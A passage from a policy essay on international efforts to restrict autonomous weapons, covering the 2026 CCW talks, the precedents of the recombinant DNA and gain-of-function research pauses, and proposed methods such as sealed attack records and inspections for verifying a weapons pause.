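That ban can be applied without measuring an error rate. An inspector with access to the software could check whether its list of targets includes people, and a tester could move a heated mannequin through the weapon's field of view to see whether the weapon attacks. Some cases would still be borderline. A profile of a pick-up truck does not represent a person, but an attack on a moving truck will almost certainly kill its driver.

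The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. The ICRC writes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of autonomous weapons likely will not know who or what will be struck. If that is true of all autonomous weapons, they are all somewhat unpredictable, and a ban has to specify how much unpredictability is too much. The July draft prohibited using a weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The ICRC valued this paragraph together with the one on predictability and reliability because the two gave practical effect to the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. Without the second paragraph, a government can more easily claim to anticipate a weapon's effects without showing any results.

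The ICRC also wanted to restrict the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are much less likely than a requisitioned bus to have become civilian by the time of the attack. Under this restriction, software would still have to tell a tank from a tractor, but not judge whether an army was temporarily using an ordinary building. The restriction appeared in the December 2025 draft but was gone by July.

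Despite these gaps, the ICRC called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations. It was willing to start from a text that lacked the ban it considered most important and argue for that ban later.

### Whether tests can deliver what the drafts assumed

Colijn and Podar criticised an earlier draft from the opposite direction to Russia and the United States. They thought the draft was wrong to rely on testing, because even a rigorously tested system may behave unpredictably and harmfully in real conditions.

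Some evidence supports this. The Ukrainian guidance module that hit all ten targets in its trials hit only about half of its targets in early combat use. Some delegates had similar concerns. One said in September that because the algorithms may be biased, tests need to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to a United Nations transcript.

One reply is to make task-based certification an international rule, so that armies may use a weapon only in conditions that testers have covered. Colijn and Podar's argument supports this rule by giving a good reason to treat untested conditions as unsafe.

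Governments could also demand a safety margin. Suppose experience showed that the rate of false engagements is up to five times as high in combat as in trials. To keep the combat rate below 1 in 1,000, testers would have to show a trial rate below 1 in 5,000, which takes about 15,000 encounters without a mistake instead of 3,000. Nobody has published the data needed to choose this factor for autonomous weapons, and a new enemy trick can push the error rate past any margin based on past experience.

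These replies work best for weapons with narrow tasks in places where little changes. For a drone that searches a city for hours, the critics may well be right that no affordable test would be enough. But removing the reliability requirement would not solve this problem, because an army could then use the same drone with less evidence that it is reliable.

### The decision of 21 November

The elements were only a recommendation, and the convention's members had to decide in November what to do with them. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*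 (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject on 29 October.

A vote like that has no direct effect in Geneva. The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal status and may propose a binding protocol. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open.

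Under the agreement, armies may continue to develop, buy and use autonomous weapons throughout the two years, subject to existing law. The Lieber Institute judges that even the September report does little more than restate that law, although the title of the institute's article credits the UN with buying time for the world to understand the weapons. That time will help only if someone uses it to collect evidence.

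### What each side wants from the next two years

The United States wants more detailed work on how existing law applies to these weapons and on measures that would help states comply with it. At the September meeting, its delegate asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions and suggested subgroups for legal and technical questions. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their legal obligations, to inform the drafting and build confidence. In November, American officials opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak.

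Russia considers existing international law fully applicable and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. It also opposes moving the subject to another forum, where Russia might lose its ability to block a decision. Türkiye said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

Treaty supporters think they have discussed the subject long enough. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 such countries, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, or about 55%. Austria's delegate warned before the November conference that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Panama's delegate proposed cutting the meetings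 to five days at most if governments were only going to repeat old discussions.

The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and said it was still imperative to act.

These governments disagree about whether rules should be binding, but they could still do some of the technical work. A subgroup like the one the United States suggested could take up France's unfinished subject and agree on what a test report should contain: the software version, the number of encounters, the conditions, every false engagement and the threshold the army chose in advance. Governments could then set different thresholds and still compare results. However, the information exchange the United States proposed would be voluntary, and the Pentagon has declined to discuss its reviews of particular weapons even in the United States.

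## How two research pauses ended and how a weapons pause could be checked

The Geneva agreement does not stop any weapons, so governments have not had to decide how a pause on them would end or how to catch a country that cheats. The 2019 roadmap proposed a pause to allow time for research. Two pauses in biology had a similar purpose, and both ended.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a gene out of one species and insert it into another, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. They called the product recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium, such as one carrying genes from a tumour virus, might escape from a laboratory and spread among people. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or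 the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) wrote that the pause could end once scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee set no threshold for either condition. It acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

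Scientists universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end it. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the evidence they had. Two British scientists presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria. The group that considered animal genes had much less evidence, because the experiments that could have answered its questions seemed too dangerous to do.

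On the last morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five voted against the final statement. Most of the people judging the evidence did this kind of research themselves. A group of critics, some of them molecular biologists, had written to ask that the pause continue until the public had more say, but the meeting never formally discussed their letter.

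The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledges how little the participants knew. They had no information, for example, on whether bacteria carrying animal genes could infect animals. They decided to match precautions to the estimated risk, from laboratory coats for the safest experiments to airlocks and compulsory showers for the most dangerous. They continued to defer a few kinds of experiment, including any with toxin genes.

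The pause therefore ended mainly because of a new procedure. The scientists could argue that they had met the second condition, because they now had a plan to stop the molecules from spreading. But the plan relied partly on weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and biologists were still developing those.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. NIH (1976) issued full guidelines that June for its own laboratories and those it funded. These did include a numerical criterion, which required researchers in some experiments to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. By the same arithmetic as for test flights, demonstrating this takes about 300 million bacteria with no survivors. That test is practical because so many bacteria fit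 into less than a millilitre of dense culture, whereas nobody could fly a drone past 300 million buses to test it.

The scientists at Asilomar turned out to be right to resume the research, but much of the evidence about its hazards came after they voted. Talbot reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that experts agreed in 1977 that K-12 was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not make it dangerous. NIH relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and completed its first plan for a programme of risk experiments in September 1979, more than four years after Asilomar. By 1983, thousands of laboratories had used the technique without any demonstrated harm.

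### Virus experiments, 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious through the air. Federal laboratories had recently mishandled anthrax and avian flu (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). The government wanted time to weigh the benefits of the research against its risks.

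The government commissioned a risk assessment from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific. The firm's analysts could compare a modified virus with a natural one, but the data on human error in laboratories were too poor to predict how often accidents would cause infections. A federal advisory board on biosecurity then used the assessment to write recommendations.

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services published a new framework for reviewing such research. According to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017), the framework was a condition for lifting the pause. An independent panel of experts would assess each proposal's safety, benefits, risks and ethics before the department considered it.

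This pause, too, ended with a review procedure, and nobody had to show that the chance of an accident was below some figure. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) defines the viruses that need the extra review with phrases such as "likely highly transmissible", which leave a lot to the reviewers' judgment. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, experts welcomed the framework, but some said it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

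A weapons pause that ended the same way might change very little, at least in the United States, because Directive 3000.09 already requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons. The independent panel is the more useful precedent, since the Pentagon's reviewers all work for the department that wants the weapons. Asilomar is also a model for ending a pause in stages. For example, governments could lift the pause on weapons that attack only warships on the open sea while keeping it on drones that search towns.

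### Why a weapons pause is harder to check

A biologist who broke the 1974 pause would have had to hide the results, which would have defeated much of the purpose of the experiment, but an army can benefit from an autonomous weapon without telling anyone it has one. NIH could also withhold money from laboratories that broke its rules, but nobody has similar power over the United States, Russia or China. Waiting while others cheat is also riskier for an army, which might lose a war, than it was for a biologist, who might have lost credit for a discovery.

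Software makes cheating easier still because, unlike an airlock, it can be changed after the inspector leaves. Nuclear inspectors had an easier job. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that a 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, but no instrument can yet distinguish a drone that selects its own targets from one that waits for an operator.

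The treaty banning biological weapons is a more discouraging comparison. After decades of negotiation, it still has no formal verification system, partly because many laboratories can do the research and most of it also has peaceful uses. Both problems apply to drone software.

### A sealed record of every attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) propose checking after each attack whether a person ordered it, which would avoid the need to inspect software. They accept that it is virtually impossible to verify that a drone has no autonomous mode. Remotely controlled drones would remain legal, but the armies using them would have to keep proof of every human decision.

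The proof starts at the operator's console, which records what the operator saw, the commands they gave, a video of their hands on the controls, and codes identifying them and the responsible commander. The army keeps this record, and a program turns it into a *hash*, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash, so the army can hand over the hash without revealing military secrets.

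A device with a public design, called a "glass box", stores the hash and the time of the command. A second glass box on the drone stores the time the weapon fired and a hash of the drone's data. The console then sends its code to the drone as evidence that the two were in contact. If the operator gave the command at 14:03:10 and the drone fired at 14:03:12, the records are consistent with human control. If the drone fired at 14:03:08, that command cannot have caused the attack.

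An international organisation would collect the hashes during inspections or over a secure link. Months later, when the details no longer mattered to the fighting, it could ask for the full record of any attack and check it against its hash. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests choosing these attacks at random or in response to suspicions.

Random checks could work well. Suppose an army makes 10,000 drone attacks in a year, and in 100 of them no person gave the order. If inspectors asked for the records of 300 attacks chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 100. If only 10 attacks had no human order, the chance would fall to about 26%.

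Researchers with access to the records could also use them to estimate how often people choose the wrong target, because the records would show what operators saw and what they decided. This estimate would be the human baseline for Arkin's comparison.

### What the records would miss

The calculation assumes that every attack is on the list. An army could cheat by using unregistered drones with no glass box. The inspectors could then check every record they held without finding anything wrong.

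A record also proves only that someone pressed a button. If software proposes a target every 20 seconds and an officer approves them all, every record will be in order. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to judge targets without relying on the machine's assessment, but a video of an officer's hands cannot show whether the officer did so. An army could also stage the evidence, as long as it did so at the time of the attack, because a hash protects false records as well as true ones.

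The drone is supposed to receive the console's code immediately after it fires, but in practice jamming has often cut a last-mile drone's radio link by then, and the drone is about to destroy itself. Altmann suggests that such a drone should send its data to the console before the attack. This would show that an operator had marked a vehicle, but not whether the drone then kept to that vehicle or picked another. In 2024 Altmann still listed the rules for self-destructing weapons among the problems to solve, and much of the drone war in Ukraine is fought with those weapons.

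Altmann considers the extra cost negligible because armies already record remotely controlled attacks and the software exists. That is probably true for a large drone that returns to base, but much less obvious for millions of disposable drones, some of which are guided by a $100 module.

The proposal would also check only how an army uses its weapons. A pause on developing or possessing the weapons would need other evidence, and so would a pause that defined a weapon by what it can do, as the Geneva elements do.

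### Declarations, inspections and wreckage

Gubrud and Altmann would combine the records with several older methods of arms control, which would catch different kinds of cheating.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of weapons and programmes | A drone in use that its owner never declared | A declared drone with undeclared software |
| Inspections of bases and exercises | Missing glass boxes, or large trials without operators | Later software changes, and small or simulated trials |
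| Behaviour in battle | More attacks than the operators could have ordered | A few autonomous attacks among many piloted ones |
| Wreckage | A missing radio, or a stored list of target types | Software that the explosion destroyed or the army encrypted |

Declarations alone are the weakest evidence because they depend on honesty, but inspectors can compare them with what they find. Altmann proposes that states exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely controlled weapons, much as European states already do for tanks.

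In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann expected inspections and intelligence to reveal any serious programme, because powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials that are hard to hide. Their argument still seems plausible for a swarm meant to destroy an armoured division. It is less convincing for a cheap drone, whose developers can train the software on recorded video and test it in a field. An army could also test the autonomous mode in combat and claim that people were piloting the drones.

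A large attack can suggest that weapons are choosing their own targets. Suppose an army has 40 operators in an area, and each needs 20 seconds to choose a target. Together they can order 120 attacks a minute. If 400 drones attack separate vehicles within one minute, the operators couldn't have chosen at least 280 of those targets in that minute. There might still be an innocent explanation, since they could have marked some targets earlier or the army might have more operators than anyone knew.

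Wreckage can expose unregistered drones that the sealed records would miss. In Zaporizhzhia it revealed both the missing antenna and the target types, but an army expecting an investigation could easily encrypt the computer and add a radio that it never used. The side that was attacked usually collects the wreckage and has a motive to accuse the other, so neutral investigators would need to reach it quickly.

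In a later article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that such measures together would make the risks of cheating outweigh its uncertain benefits. Their conclusion depends on how large those benefits are, and they wrote before jamming in Ukraine greatly increased the appeal of drones that need no operator.

### Limiting only what inspectors can see

Some experts doubt that rules about software can ever be checked well enough. If they are right, a verifiable agreement has to limit things that are visible from the outside and hard to change. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) gives size, weight, endurance and payload as examples. Governments that feared swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software can do. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile,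 because it was harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would solve the problem of software updates, but armies would have to give up piloted drones as well as autonomous ones. Ukraine would be very unlikely to agree to that during the war. Altmann agrees that such a ban would be the easiest to verify, but thinks it is too late because so many countries already have these vehicles. Soldiers could also get around the ban by attaching a grenade to a civilian drone.

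A narrower rule might ban armed drones that have no means of receiving commands in flight. Inspectors could check for a radio or a control cable without seeing any software. The rule would cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, but not a similar one with an unused radio.

Scharre and Lamberth also consider rules about visible behaviour, such as how close an armed drone boat may come to another ship. Each navy could write its own software, and its rivals could see whether the boats kept their distance. Such rules would address the risk of accidental escalation at sea fairly well. They would not help with a drone that selects a target over land, because an observer sees the same dive whether a person or a program chose the target.

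Other experts question whether a pause needs formal verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM, a supporter of a ban replies that blinding lasers are easy to define and that their use is easy to prove afterwards. A doctor can recognise a laser injury, but autonomous and piloted drones leave the same wounds.

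### What AI researchers propose

AI researchers have begun to look for ways to check the software itself. The 2026 paper that describes the missile inspections recommends that governments first agree on which parts of a military system to share with inspectors, such as its code, training data or logs. It also calls for tamper-resistant safeguards. Scharre and Lamberth mention related ideas, including programs that verify how software behaves without revealing its secrets and devices that continuously monitor for changes.

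A version of this could build on the sealed records. Inspectors would test a drone's software, store its hash, and require a chip in the drone to refuse any program with a different hash. Each update would need a new inspection. But the army owns the drone and could replace the chip or add a second computer. Inspectors could open a random sample of drones to look for such changes, but they would also need to be sure the army had shown them all its drones.

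The 2026 paper also suggests monitoring how much computing power armies use to develop military AI. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that computing power may be more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally. Monitoring could be useful for the large language models that advise commanders, which take enormous data centres to train. It looks much less promising for drones, because software that recognises propane tanks or trucks needs little computing power to train. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia ran on a small commercial computer made by the American company Nvidia.

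Work on all of these methods can begin before there is a treaty. Altmann suggests that states could voluntarily keep sealed records and give the hashes to an intermediary that both sides trust. Engineers could also build the glass boxes now and pay other teams to try to cheat the boxes, first in simulations and then on real drones. Britain and Norway once rehearsed inspections of nuclear disarmament together without either having to reveal a real weapon, and Altmann cites their project as a model.
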